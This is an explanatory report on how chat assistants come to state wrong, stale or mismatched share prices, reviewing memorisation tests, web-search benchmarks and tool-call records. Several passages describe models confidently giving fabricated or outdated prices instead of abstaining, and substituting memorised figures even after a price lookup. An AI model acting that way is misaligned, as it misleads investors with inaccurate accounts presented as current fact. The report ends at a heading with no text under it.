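# Wrong prices and stale figures in investment advice from language models

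## How a chat assistant comes to state a share price

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue text plausibly. Retail investors (private people investing their own money) use these assistants to ask about shares. They typically ask what a share costs and whether now is a good time to buy it.

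Anyone can check the share price an assistant states. Its investment advice calls for judgement, but the assistant needs the current price to work out whether the share looks cheap against the company's profits, how far it has dropped from its peak, and whether it is close to a support level (a price at which traders expect enough buyers to stop a fall). If the price is wrong, the advice is wrong too, however sensible the reasoning.

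A chat assistant can produce a share price from what it learned in training, take one from a web page it finds by searching, or request one from a price service and copy the reply. A large part of the problem is that the answer may look the same in all three cases.

### Recall from training

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. At each step, it computes how likely every possible next piece is, given the text so far, and adds one of the likelier ones. Those likelihoods come from training, in which the developer runs text through the model and adjusts the model until its predictions fit that text.

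*MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), a study of memorisation in financial forecasting, used the prompt "On January 15, 2021, AAPL stock closed at". (AAPL is Apple's ticker, the code for its shares on an exchange.) The natural continuation is a dollar amount. If the training text repeated that day's close often enough, the model may produce the correct amount. If it didn't, the model will still tend to produce an amount with two decimals and roughly the right number of digits, because share prices are usually written that way. The model doesn't look up the price in either case, so a figure given to the cent is not evidence that it comes from a record.

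In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models' false statements have a more general cause than word-by-word prediction. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's date of birth, but only if it knew it. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so learning a million of them does not help with the next one. The paper proves that, after the first stage of training, the share of such facts a model gets wrong should be at least as large as the share that appeared exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least a fifth of them wrong. This result does not depend on the model predicting one word at a time. A closing price is somewhat easier to guess than a birthday because Tuesday's price narrows down Wednesday's, but a price in dollars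 and cents has thousands of possible wrong answers, while a birthday has only 364.

That explains the errors but not why the model doesn't answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model that always guesses outscores one that admits uncertainty. Tuning models to do well on such tests discourages abstention, which means declining to give a figure when there is no reliable basis for one.

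Even a model with perfect recall of its training text could not state today's share price from memory, because its training data contains little or nothing after a date called the knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page puts that model's cutoff at 30 April 2026. The company unveiled the model on 3 September, as Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, so the training data was already missing four months of prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a cutoff in June and a release date of 1 September 2026, which is a shorter gap, but a share price can still change a lot in that time.

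The cutoff is also less exact than a single date suggests. Anthropic publishes a "reliable" cutoff, the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive, and this can fall well before the training data ends. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's overview lists a reliable cutoff of February 2025, while its *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the data runs to July 2025. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimated cutoffs by asking models 1,713 questions about news events and looking for the date at which the answers got abruptly worse. Claude Sonnet 4 had two such dates, February 2023 and December 2024. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the drop came in September 2023, although OpenAI declared a cutoff of July 2024 and the model's own answer, when asked, was September 2021. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge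 may also extend a few months past the stated date. So a user who asks the assistant how recent its information is may get a wrong answer.

The word "now" can also mislead. An article from 2021 may have used a phrase like "currently trades at", which doesn't show whether the price is out of date.

### Web search

Instead of relying on memory, a model can answer from data fetched for the question, which is called grounding. In grounding with search, software finds web pages and adds text from them to the model's input. The model still produces its answer by continuing the text, but it can now copy a price from that input.

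ChatGPT may search the web automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also turn search on manually, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. The system typically rewrites the question into one or more short queries and may send narrower ones after the first results come back. In an example from *Stream RAG* (2025), a test of spoken assistants, the model turned a spoken question about a fund's current price into the query "Tortoise Midstream Energy Fund stock price". The query omits the word "current", and the date of the price the model sees will depend on which page ranks highest.

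Pęzik and colleagues note that models with access to search may not recognise a question as time-sensitive when the time element is only implicit. "Is this share cheap?" depends on today's price as much as "What does this share cost?" does, but less obviously, so a model could answer it from memory without searching.

A chat assistant can also find a page and still return the wrong number. OpenAI warns users that results can be "incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and advises them to check when a source was published. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a test of financial search, notes that online evidence can mix old and current values, different reporting periods and different definitions of the same measure. For example, a page about a share may show this morning's price at the top and last month's in the article underneath.

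### A call to a price service

The third route is a tool call, in which the model writes a structured request to outside software and the reply is added to the text the model reads. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide breaks the process into five steps. The application sends the model the user's question with a list of available tools. The model returns a request to use one of them. The application's own code carries out the request, so the model never contacts the price service itself. The application then sends the result back to the model and receives the final answer.

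A test record in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) shows the whole process for one share. The user asks for Nvidia's current price, and the model outputs `get_stock_info(symbol="NVDA")`. The call returns a price of 220.34, a change of 0.34 per cent, a volume of 1.234 and moving averages of the price over the last 5 and 20 days. The model then tells the user that Nvidia's current price is $220.34, up 0.34 per cent today, on a volume of 1.234 million shares.

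The price in the answer matches the record, but the record gives no currency, date or unit for the volume. The model added "dollars", "today" and "million", perhaps from the tool's description or from patterns learned in training. These are reasonable guesses, but the answer could have read exactly the same if the service had returned the previous evening's price.

In *Stream RAG*, the same spoken question became both a web query and a request to a price service. The request had separate fields for the market identifier, the measure and the time, which made those choices explicit. With a web query, they depend on the page found. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that gets live quotes from the data provider Finnhub, discards each one after 60 seconds, and returns an error when a quote fails.

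A tool can supply the current price only if the model calls it. Under the default setting described by OpenAI, the model determines whether to use a tool. Developers can require a call with some models, but Anthropic notes that Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if they try. Even after making the call, a model may still give a price from memory. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of how models use tools, includes the instruction "DO NOT substitute a memorized price". The sample code in Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* includes a similar instruction to answer only with the tool's output.

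In consumer products, the last two routes overlap. When OpenAI added search to ChatGPT in 2024, it also brought in data providers for categories including stocks, according to *Introducing ChatGPT search*. OpenAI's *Alpaca* page describes an add-on that supplies live and historical quotes inside a conversation and can also place orders there.

### What "the price" can mean

So far "the price" has stood for one number. At any given moment a share has several, all of them correct.

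The last trade is what the most recent buyer paid. The official close is the price the exchange publishes for a finished session, and newspapers and charts mostly use it. Trading before the opening or after the close can move the last trade away from the official close. *Real time stock market data for ChatGPT*, a guide from the vendor QVeris, warns against comparing the two without explanation. A delayed quote is an actual price from some minutes ago. Free websites show delayed quotes where the exchange's rules or their own licence don't allow live ones. Someone about to buy cares about the ask, the lowest price at which anyone is currently offering to sell.

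The "latest" price also needs a definition. For US shares, Wang and colleagues use the last settled session, so the correct answer in their test on Monday 14 September 2026 was the close of Friday the 11th. A quote from Monday's unfinished session would have been wrong, even though it was a real price. Some Hong Kong shares go whole days without a trade, so their latest session is the last day they traded, though public pages may show a row for the current day with zero volume.

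Data providers also adjust past prices for stock splits, which divide each share into several and lower the price in proportion. If a company splits a $3,400 share into twenty, each new share starts at about $170 and shareholders lose nothing. A chart of the raw prices would show a 95 per cent fall, so providers divide all the earlier prices by twenty. Many adjust for dividends as well, since a share price normally drops by about the amount of the dividend when new buyers stop being entitled to it. One past day therefore has at least two correct closing prices, the one people saw at the time and the one on today's chart. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on historical month-end prices and undoes the split adjustments to recover the price as quoted at the time. Other researchers may keep the adjusted prices, so a model could pass one test and fail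 the other with the same answer.

A company's shares can trade in two countries at once, in different currencies, so a ticker alone may lead the assistant to the wrong listing. The London Stock Exchange quotes most shares in pence, so a figure of 450 there means £4.50.

### Three kinds of wrong figure

A fabricated figure is a number the model produced that matches no value in any source. The clearest case is a price, say $41.20, quoted for a company that has never issued tradable shares, because the model had no real price to learn. Fabrication is hard to prove for a famous share, which has traded at so many prices that almost any plausible number was once right. Rajpurohit and colleagues recorded Mistral-7B, a small open model, giving $1.00 as the price of Tesla. This may have been a pure guess, or it may have been a trace of Tesla's earliest prices, which are around a dollar on charts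 adjusted for later splits.

A stale figure was once correct but is presented as current. The same model put Amazon at $3,400 when the live quote was $254.21. The higher figure matches Amazon's price before its stock split, so a reader comparing it with a brokerage screen would think the share price had collapsed.

A mismatched figure is a real number that belongs to a different company, period, currency or measure from the one asked about. When Rajpurohit and colleagues asked their prototype how Nvidia's revenue had changed, it took figures from a sample file on AMD, a rival chipmaker, and presented them as Nvidia's. Shen (2025), in *GenAI on Wall Street*, gives a hypothetical example of a mismatch that would cost money directly, in which a client orders shares in Apple Hospitality, a hotel company with the ticker APLE, and the assistant mistakes it for Apple (AAPL).

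Whether an old price is stale or mismatched depends on the question. It is stale if the user asked for the current price, and mismatched if the user asked about a different past date, such as the close in March 2023. To tell the kinds of error apart, an investigator needs the figure's provenance, which is a record of its source, date and measure. A search result or a tool call can leave such a record. An answer from the model's memory leaves none, so the investigator has to compare the number with old price tables and make an informed guess.

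### The kinds of evidence

In a controlled test, researchers ask a fixed set of questions with known answers and change one thing at a time, which can show what causes an error. Rajpurohit and colleagues, for instance, asked one model for ten share prices with and without a live quote. Such tests often bypass the consumer product, with its search function and warnings, and the model may be older or smaller than the ones people use. Prices are especially hard to test because an answer key is out of date by the next day. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by storing each answer as a small program that fetches the current value.

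In an audit, the auditor types questions into the public version of an assistant, as a customer would, and has someone judge the replies. This shows what a customer would have seen, but usually not how the assistant arrived at a price, and the company may have changed the product by the time the audit is published.

Neither method shows what people do with the answers. Surveys can measure how many investors say they consult a chatbot and how much they say they trust it, though these self-reports may be inaccurate. Behavioural experiments randomly assign some participants to see an assistant's advice and compare their decisions with those of the other participants. These experiments can establish cause and effect, but they typically use small stakes and a made-up portfolio. Brokers' trading records cover decisions made with real money, but they do not normally include the conversation that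 came before an order.

Case reports (complaints, court filings, news stories about one investor) sometimes contain both the conversation and the trade. They can show that a particular chain of events is possible and how it unfolded. They come to light because something went wrong, so nobody can use them to work out how often such events happen.

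## Tests of prices answered from memory

Researchers test a model's memory for prices by removing its access to the web and all price services, asking what a share cost, and comparing the answer with market data. The worst results come from small models that few investors use. Larger models give well-known prices quite accurately for dates up to their knowledge cutoff, but tend to give old prices for later dates.

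### An early test on Llama 2

Kang and Liu (2023), in *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance*, asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, for the highest and lowest prices of 70 randomly chosen stocks on each of four dates between May and August 2022, a total of 560 questions. They used the smallest version of the model, both in raw form and tuned for chat. All four dates fell within the period covered by its training data, so the data could in principle have included the prices.

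Neither the chat form nor the raw form gave any price that was right to the cent. The chat form got the whole-dollar part right 2.7 per cent of the time. The average error was $6,380.50 for the chat form and $6,357.60 for the raw form.

A typical answer was probably not thousands of dollars out, because a single huge miss can raise the average that much. The chat form's misses add up to about $3.57 million. The average would have been about the same if 559 answers had each been $30 out and one had been $3.56 million out, perhaps because the model joined a trading volume to the price.

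A second run suggests that something like this happened. Kang and Liu put eight sample questions and answers before the real one, all about a single company whose shares cost between $8.81 and $12.13. The chat form's average error fell to $234.50. The true prices were the same in both runs, so the huge misses must have come from wildly wrong answers rather than an unusually expensive share. But only 3.4 per cent of answers were now right to the dollar, and still none were right to the cent. The samples had shown the model roughly how big a share price is, but this didn't help it know what a particular share cost. The median (the middle miss when all are ranked by size) would have described the typical answer much better than the mean, the only average the paper reports.

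The model may not have known which companies the questions were about. In a separate test on randomly chosen tickers, the chat version named the right company 16.5 per cent of the time. Newer models rarely have this problem with large companies. *FinAI Data Assistant* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's models matched Nasdaq-100 companies to their tickers almost perfectly.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models at the time, declined all 560 price questions. Kang and Liu reasonably praise them for refusing, since a refusal misleads nobody. But the refusals don't show what the models remembered, because a developer can train a model to decline price questions whether or not it could answer them. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released the following year, answered most questions of this kind.

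The researchers also gave the models a function to call, which takes a ticker, a date and the word "highest" or "lowest". With written instructions alone, the request was correct in 91.2 per cent of the chat form's valid replies and 76.4 per cent of the raw form's, but more than half of the raw form's replies weren't valid. After one worked example, every valid reply from either form was correct, and nearly all replies were valid (97.4 per cent for the raw form and 99.8 for the chat form). So a model with no useful memory of prices could still write a correct request for them, because everything the request needs is in the user's question. A reply counted as correct if its code matched the expected code, so the experiment doesn't cover how a model uses the price it gets back.

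### Ten prices from Mistral-7B

Rajpurohit and colleagues ran a similar test in November 2026, this time on current prices. They used Mistral-7B, a 2023 model about as small as the Llama 2 model above, and asked it once for the share price of each of ten large US technology companies. No answer came within 5 per cent of the live price, and the average error was 210 per cent. When they supplied the live quotes, the model repeated all ten prices exactly.

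Ten answers from a small, old model can't give an error rate for today's assistants. The 210 per cent average also has the same weakness as the dollar average, since Amazon alone, with an error of 1,237 per cent, accounts for about 124 of the 210 points, and Alphabet for another 40. The other eight answers were wrong by about 57 per cent on average. Percentage errors also give more weight to prices that are too high, because a price that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100 per cent. The model answered $1.00 for Tesla, against a live quote of $407.43, but that error counts for only about a twelfth as much as the one for Amazon.

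The answer for Amazon was $3,400, about 13 times the live quote of $254.21, and it contains two errors that partly offset each other. The price predates Amazon's twenty-for-one split in 2022, and adjusting for the split gives $170. That is still 33 per cent too low, because the share had risen by about half since the $3,400 price was current.

Alphabet also split its shares twenty for one in 2022. Adjusted for the split, the model's $1,630 becomes $81.50, which is 75 per cent below the live price of $322.88. After both companies' splits are accounted for, the model's error is much larger for Alphabet than for Amazon, although the published error for Alphabet is only a third as large.

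The model's answer for Nvidia, $163 against a live price of $217.95, appears to be its most accurate, but this may be a coincidence. Nvidia split its shares ten for one in June 2024, after Mistral-7B came out. If the model reproduced a real price from its training data, that price was for the old shares and is equivalent to $16.30 now, about 93 per cent below the live price.

A stock split can make an old price easier for a user to spot, as with Amazon's $3,400. A model trained after the split would be more likely to give a price like $170, which a user who didn't check would have no particular reason to doubt.

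Rajpurohit and colleagues conclude that the problem was missing data and that the remedy is to supply it, not to use a larger model. They must be right about current prices, since no training text can contain them. But they didn't ask a larger model for prices, and larger models remember much more and sometimes decline to answer.

### What larger models remember

The most detailed evidence is about an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with a cutoff of October 2023. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked it, without giving it any other information, for the closing levels of the main US share indices on each trading day since 1990 and for the month-end prices of individual shares. To compare large and small companies, they sorted US shares into five groups by company market value and drew 50 from each group every year.

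| What GPT-4o had to recall | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after the cutoff | Questions declined after the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 index | 0.61% | 16.87% | 62 of 354 |
| Shares of the largest companies | 3.16% | 27.32% | 348 of 738 |
| Shares of the smallest companies | 15.24% | 97.83% | 479 of 717 |
| Meta | 0.37% | 29.60% | 12 of 17 |
| Apple | 36.44% | 15.46% | 6 of 17 |
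| Nvidia | 23.92% | 436.43% | 9 of 17 |

(The "before" figures for the largest and smallest companies cover 2014 to September 2023. The other rows go back to 1990, or to the company's first prices if those are later.)

The pattern fits how models learn from text. Newspapers print the level of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, every day, and thousands of articles repeat it. Very few people write about the price of a small company. For prices since 1990, GPT-4o's error for the smallest companies was 24.70 per cent, and the model declined to answer more than a third of the questions. An investor who tested a chatbot on the S&P 500 and Meta would greatly overestimate its memory for other prices.

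Apple doesn't fit, because it is one of the most written-about shares in the world. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point to its longer history, since the training text may hold less about the early prices. Stock splits could also explain it. Apple split its shares four times between 1990 and 2023, and Meta never did. If the answer key uses prices as quoted at the time and the model gives the split-adjusted price from a later chart, the answer will look far too low. GPT-4o's Apple answers were too low by 35 per cent on average, and nearly all of the error was in that direction. When the researchers added the two previous month-end prices to the question, the error fell to 5.89 per cent. Recent prices would help any guess, but they would also show the model which scale to use. Some of the Apple answers counted as errors may therefore have been correct split-adjusted prices.

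Other large models have done well on recent, well-known shares. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 about prices between January 2022 and June 2023. One question was about Nvidia's close on 15 March 2022, which was $229.73. An answer within 1 per cent earned a full point and one within 3 per cent earned half a point. The models scored 85.37 per cent on average. This score includes half points, so fewer than 85 per cent of the answers may have been within 1 per cent, but it is still far better than Llama 2's record.

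Kim and colleagues gave three OpenAI models, including the newer GPT-5, ten daily closing prices and asked for the next ten. All three made significantly smaller errors when the dates fell before their training cutoff. Memory probably helped, because the cutoff shouldn't have mattered if the models were only extending a trend, unless the market happened to be more volatile afterwards. The same comparison for companies' revenue and net income showed no such advantage.

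A model can also recall a price move from news coverage. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave the open model Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its ticker and a date, and asked whether the share rose or fell that day. On 28 July 2020 the camera company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and on 29 July its shares rose by as much as 318 per cent. For 29 July, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99 per cent. The question didn't mention the loan, but months of press coverage had linked the company and the date to a sharp rise.

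Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, found that a model's recall of official statistics was similarly uneven. In *Total Recall?*, they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet without search or tools. The model gave quarterly unemployment and inflation figures fairly accurately back to the Second World War. For economic growth and industrial production, which vary more from quarter to quarter, it caught the booms and recessions but missed many of the swings in between. For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 1.07 for growth.

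The US government publishes a first estimate of economic growth and revises it later. When Crane and colleagues asked Claude for the revised figure, its answers behaved like a mixture of roughly 60 per cent revised figure and 40 per cent first estimate. An answer between the two may be a fabricated figure that matches no source. Closing share prices aren't revised this way, but data providers adjust them for splits and dividends. A model could therefore blend two versions of a share price too, though the study didn't test this.

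They also found that for most series the errors roughly doubled over the year before the cutoff, though this result is based on a small number of quarters. They suggest that the training data contains less text about those months, because books and academic papers about a period appear long after it. If the same holds for share prices, a model asked for today's price may give one from some time before its cutoff.

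### After the cutoff

GPT-4o's answers for the S&P 500 after October 2023 were almost all too low. They were off by 16.87 per cent on average, with an average signed error of −16.78 per cent. The index was rising, and the model gave levels typical of an earlier period. These figures are in effect stale, even when they don't match the index's level on any particular day.

GPT-4o's error of 436 per cent for Nvidia comes from only eight answers, and the ten-for-one share split of June 2024 probably accounts for much of it. The model's training data ended before the split, so any Nvidia price in it was for pre-split shares. When the question included the two previous month-end prices, the model's errors for the other six big technology companies fell to between 3 and 11 per cent, but its error for Nvidia was still 99 per cent. For the month of the split, the prices in the question were also from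 before the split.

GPT-4o refused to answer more often when asked about dates after its cutoff. For the smallest companies, its refusal rate rose from about 2 per cent between 2014 and the cutoff to two thirds afterwards. But it refused fewer than half of the questions about the largest companies, and it gave a number for the S&P 500 on more than four days out of five. It answered most often about the companies and indexes with the most training data, which are also the ones retail investors are most likely to ask about.

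The model's confidence ratings were not much use either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked it to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, but for individual shares between 2014 and the cutoff, the ratings had almost no correlation with the size of the error.

How the researcher words the question affects how often a model abstains. Gao and colleagues offered Llama-3.3-70B three answers, "up", "down" and "unknown", and told it to choose "unknown" if it didn't recall the day. For dates in the year after its cutoff, the probability it gave to "up" and "down" fell almost to zero. Crane and colleagues got many ranges and failures to answer in their early attempts, so they told Claude to always give an answer and to avoid ranges. It then supplied figures up to 2027, three years past its cutoff. This doesn't show that Claude would have done so unprompted, although a user who writes "just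 give me the number" gives it much the same instruction.

A model can therefore look reliable in a test on past data and fail on the question people ask. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan, 2026) found this with US inflation. ChatGPT's forecasts looked as good as standard ones when the researchers had it pretend to be in the past, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and stale.

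The evidence is less direct for the newest models. Wang and colleagues' main results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 come from tests with web search on, and studies of memory in 2026 have tended to test recall of directions and returns instead of prices. *MemTrial* (2026) tested whether eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could recall the returns on broad asset classes when given only a date. All of them could to some extent for dates before their cutoffs, but hardly at all for later dates. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, correctly gave the direction of the share's move for 59.2 per cent of earnings announcements before its cutoff.

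That last result is weaker evidence of memory than it may seem, because a model without memory could score above 50 per cent. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models about economic growth in past quarters, using only models trained on text from before those quarters. Some of these models scored up to 0.64 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, apparently because they associated certain periods with strong or weak growth. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.61 on the same scale, though on different questions.

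Tests on general knowledge gave similar results to the price tests. In *SealQA* (2025), a set of difficult questions, GPT-4.1 without search got 21.5 per cent right on questions whose answers never change and 1.6 per cent on those whose answers change quickly. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), which covers changing facts, including company revenue and stock listings, adding web search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model.

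### Where a user still meets an answer from memory

The obvious case is a model with no connection to live data, which will either decline to give a price or answer from memory. Some people run open models this way on their own computers, and some apps pass questions to a model without giving it search or a price service.

An assistant with search may also answer from memory if it doesn't recognise that a question depends on today's price. Even when it looks up that price, it may fill in the other numbers from memory, such as last year's high or the price before the latest results. The correct current price then makes the other numbers look as if they were looked up too.

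A model's memory is most reliable for questions about the past, but even a correctly recalled price can mislead. Suppose someone bought ten Nvidia shares at the close on 15 March 2022 and asks in November 2026 what they paid per share. A large model may well recall the correct price, $229.73. Comparing it with the live price of $217.95 in the test by Rajpurohit and colleagues suggests a small loss. But the stock has since split ten for one, so the investor now owns a hundred shares, and the $2,297 they paid has become $21,795.

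## Tests of current figures found by web search

A model that searches the web for a share price has to pick the right figure from the pages it finds. *FinSearchComp* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a test of financial search, gives an example from August 2025. Asked for Walmart's current share price, a chatbot found nine sources. Three were nearly identical "stock price forecast" pages that gave the current price as $96.02. An article from July put it at around $95.67, and another page gave Goldman Sachs's target price of $114. The chatbot answered $96.08, that day's closing price, which matched an entry from a financial database run by the Chinese company Tencent.

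The chatbot's answer was correct here, and even $96.02 would have been only six cents off. When a share moves sharply during the day, its morning price can differ from the close by several per cent. Two up-to-date pages can also show different figures if they define a measure differently.

### How LiveSearch works

Wang and colleagues built LiveSearch to measure how often current models find the right figure on the open web. Each question comes with a program that fetches its current answer and a rule for how closely a reply must match that answer.

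One question asks for the closing price of Beijing Automotive, a Hong Kong-listed carmaker, on the latest trading day. Its program requests the company's recent prices from a professional data service, selects the row with the latest date and rounds the closing price. The question contains no date. Every day an automatic job updates the dates in the request, runs the program again and saves the result. A language model worded the questions but isn't used to produce the answers, which are as accurate as the data service.

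The models under test had no access to that service and could only search the web and read pages. In the runs that Wang and colleagues examined for errors, each model had up to 15 turns per question, and its instructions included the date and a direction to rely on what it found instead of its memory. A consumer's assistant might lack the current date or answer without searching, and this setup removes both problems.

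DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 76.7 per cent of the answers right, Claude Opus 5 76.2, GPT-6 Astra and Step 5 Preview 74.5 each, GLM-5.3 73.3 and Kimi K3 70.9.

The order probably doesn't mean much. Wang and colleagues also followed three models on the same 85 questions on 14 and 16 September 2026. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, got 57 right on both days, but 11 of its right answers had become wrong and 11 of its wrong answers had become right. With that much movement between runs, a gap of six points between first and last could easily be chance. (Several of the researchers, including Wang, work at StepFun, which makes Step 5 Preview.)

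The questions are also harder than the ones most people ask. Before the main test, Wang and colleagues dropped every type of question that all five models in a preliminary run had answered correctly. They also spread the questions evenly from obscure companies to famous ones, judging fame by how many search results mentioned the name. In an earlier pilot, all 11 models got the same 41 of 86 questions right. Nearly every model could answer plain questions about the share prices and balance sheets of companies listed in mainland China. So someone who asks for a famous company's last closing price should get the right figure more than three-quarters of the time.

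It is hard to say how much more often, particularly for someone asking in English about US shares. All the questions are in Chinese, and about half of those in the September comparisons concern Hong Kong shares.

The scoring also adds some uncertainty, because a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, marks each answer right or wrong. Hu and colleagues used a similar automatic judge and checked it against human markers. The two agreed on about 92 per cent of answers about current figures and at least 95 per cent of answers about historical ones. A disagreement rate of 8 per cent is larger than the gap between LiveSearch's best and worst models.

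### How long a figure stays correct

LiveSearch saves its answers every day, so researchers can measure how quickly a correct figure goes out of date. Wang and colleagues compared the answers from Monday 14, Tuesday 15 and Wednesday 16 September for the 109 questions that had an answer on all three days. The correct answer changed at least once for 76 of these questions, or 70 per cent.

They then resubmitted each day's correct answers the next day. On Tuesday, 66 of Monday's 109 answers failed, and on Wednesday, 68 of Tuesday's failed. An assistant that copied its figures from a day-old page that was accurate when published would therefore have got about 60 per cent of these questions wrong. On Wednesday, 71 of Monday's answers failed, only five more than on Tuesday, so most of the figures that expired did so within a day.

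Whether an answer changed depended largely on the kind of figure. The answers changed for all 18 questions about trading in US shares and for 45 of the 54 about trading in Hong Kong shares, while interest rates barely moved. The answer to a question about a Chinese bank deposit rate was 1.30 per cent on all three days. The record behind it, dated 15 January, was eight months old but still current, so a system that rejected every figure with an old date would discard some correct ones.

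Four answers failed on Tuesday and were right again on Wednesday. In one case, the daily change in a share's adjusted price rounded to minus one Hong Kong cent on Monday, plus one on Tuesday and minus one on Wednesday, so an assistant that repeated Monday's figure on Wednesday would have passed by luck.

These results measure how long an answer stays exact, which is not quite the same as how long it stays useful. LiveSearch allows for rounding and a small error but gives no partial credit, so a price that is off by a few per cent fails, just as last year's price would. A slightly outdated price may not matter to someone who plans to hold a share for ten years, but it probably matters to someone about to place an order at a fixed price.

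Finding old pages doesn't explain very well why the models missed a quarter of the questions. Of the 85 questions, 56 had different correct answers on 14 and 16 September, and 29 had the same answer on both dates. On the 16th, the three models got between 70 and 75 per cent of the changed questions right, but only 52 to 62 per cent of the unchanged ones. Two days earlier they had done slightly better on the unchanged group. The groups are small, but a model that mostly repeated old figures should have done much worse on the questions whose answers had changed.

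### Why the models got figures wrong

Wang and colleagues found that the models typically ran several searches and compared two or three pages before answering, so lack of effort wasn't the main reason for the errors either. Most of the wrong answers came from mismatches between the figures on the pages and what the question asked for.

Some errors came from using the wrong definition. When asked for the daily trading value of a US share, which is the total amount of money that changed hands, models multiplied the number of shares traded by the closing price. This is only approximate, because buyers pay different prices over the day. On a quiet day the error is very small. For Walmart on 27 August 2025, it was less than 0.1 per cent, based on the figures in the database entry recorded by Hu and colleagues. The error can grow when the price swings.

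Models also made errors by choosing the wrong "latest" session. A small Hong Kong company's shares had a trading volume of 50,000 on 15 September. On the 16th, the data service still listed the 15th as the latest session, so 50,000 was still the correct answer. A model that read an empty row for the 16th on a public page would report a volume of zero.

A model can also rely on a secondary source without checking the original. Some models gave the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds as 1.247 per cent, taken from a website that collects figures from elsewhere. Other models found the official figure, 1.2439 per cent.

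The bond error is about three thousandths of a percentage point, and no private investor would lose money over it. Mistaking a day without trading for a collapse in investor interest could matter more. LiveSearch counts each as one wrong answer, so its error rate doesn't measure how often errors are harmful.

Research on news questions points to a similar weakness. For its audit *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Stanford's AI institute, HAI, asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. The best systems got about 95 per cent right. The chatbots failed to find a relevant page in 38.8 per cent of the 1,497 wrong answers, and in another 32.7 per cent they relied on a page on the same subject that reported different facts. For example, a BBC Hindi story put Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors at 7 per cent, but a chatbot answered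 10 after finding an industry website that gave 10 to 12 per cent. When the chatbots found a correct source, they almost always took the right answer from it. Spain's securities regulator has also seen data-retrieval errors in public chatbots.

A false detail in a question can make a model's answer less accurate. When the Stanford researchers added one to each question about the US and Canada, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 19 per cent and Grok 4's to 70 per cent. All four models in this part of the study had scored at least 88 per cent on ordinary questions. An investor would make the same kind of mistake by asking why a share fell yesterday when it rose.

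*FinFIRST* (2026) tested 15 model configurations on 123 financial research tasks and examined the evidence as well as the final answers. In 17.48 per cent of the attempts that reached the right answer, the evidence was incomplete or impossible to verify. A user can't easily tell such an answer from a lucky guess.

### FinSearchComp's questions on current figures

Hu and colleagues first published FinSearchComp in September 2025, with 635 questions and results for 21 models and products. Of these questions, 244 are about current figures, 134 for global markets and 110 for Greater China. These 244 are closer to what a retail investor might type than most LiveSearch questions are. Examples include questions about the latest closing price of the energy company Bloom Energy and the latest opening price of Starbucks.

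Financial experts wrote the questions and prepared code to fetch each answer. The researchers ran the test after the markets had closed, so that prices would not move while a model was working. They accepted only rounding differences for shares and the main indices, but accepted exchange rates anywhere within the day's range, plus a small margin. They told the judge to ignore dates, so a correct price with the wrong date would pass.

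In August 2025, Hu and colleagues found that most of the chatbots they tested did not find current figures reliably, and that accuracy varied widely. On global markets, Grok 4 got 87.3 per cent of questions right and GPT-5 Thinking 76.9, while DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own website got 17.9. On Greater China, ByteDance's chatbot DouBao did best with 88.3 per cent, and Grok 4 got 64.9. Models without search got nothing right on global markets. Human experts with search tools answered every question correctly in both groups, and Hu and colleagues estimate that a question like this takes an analyst one or two minutes.

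Chatbots sometimes failed to search, used outdated pages, chose the wrong one of several conflicting sources, or gave an opening price instead of a closing price. DouBao scored 26.5 points lower on average in its reasoning mode, which works through a problem at length before answering. The researchers suspect that it overcomplicated simple questions. But of two DeepSeek models in Tencent's YuanBao app, the reasoning model did slightly better.

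GPT-5 Thinking and DouBao had add-ons for financial data as well as web search. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 37.3 per cent on its own website and 69.2 per cent in YuanBao, which also has such an add-on. The two services may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that a direct price feed could prevent many of these errors.

### RT-QA's broader test

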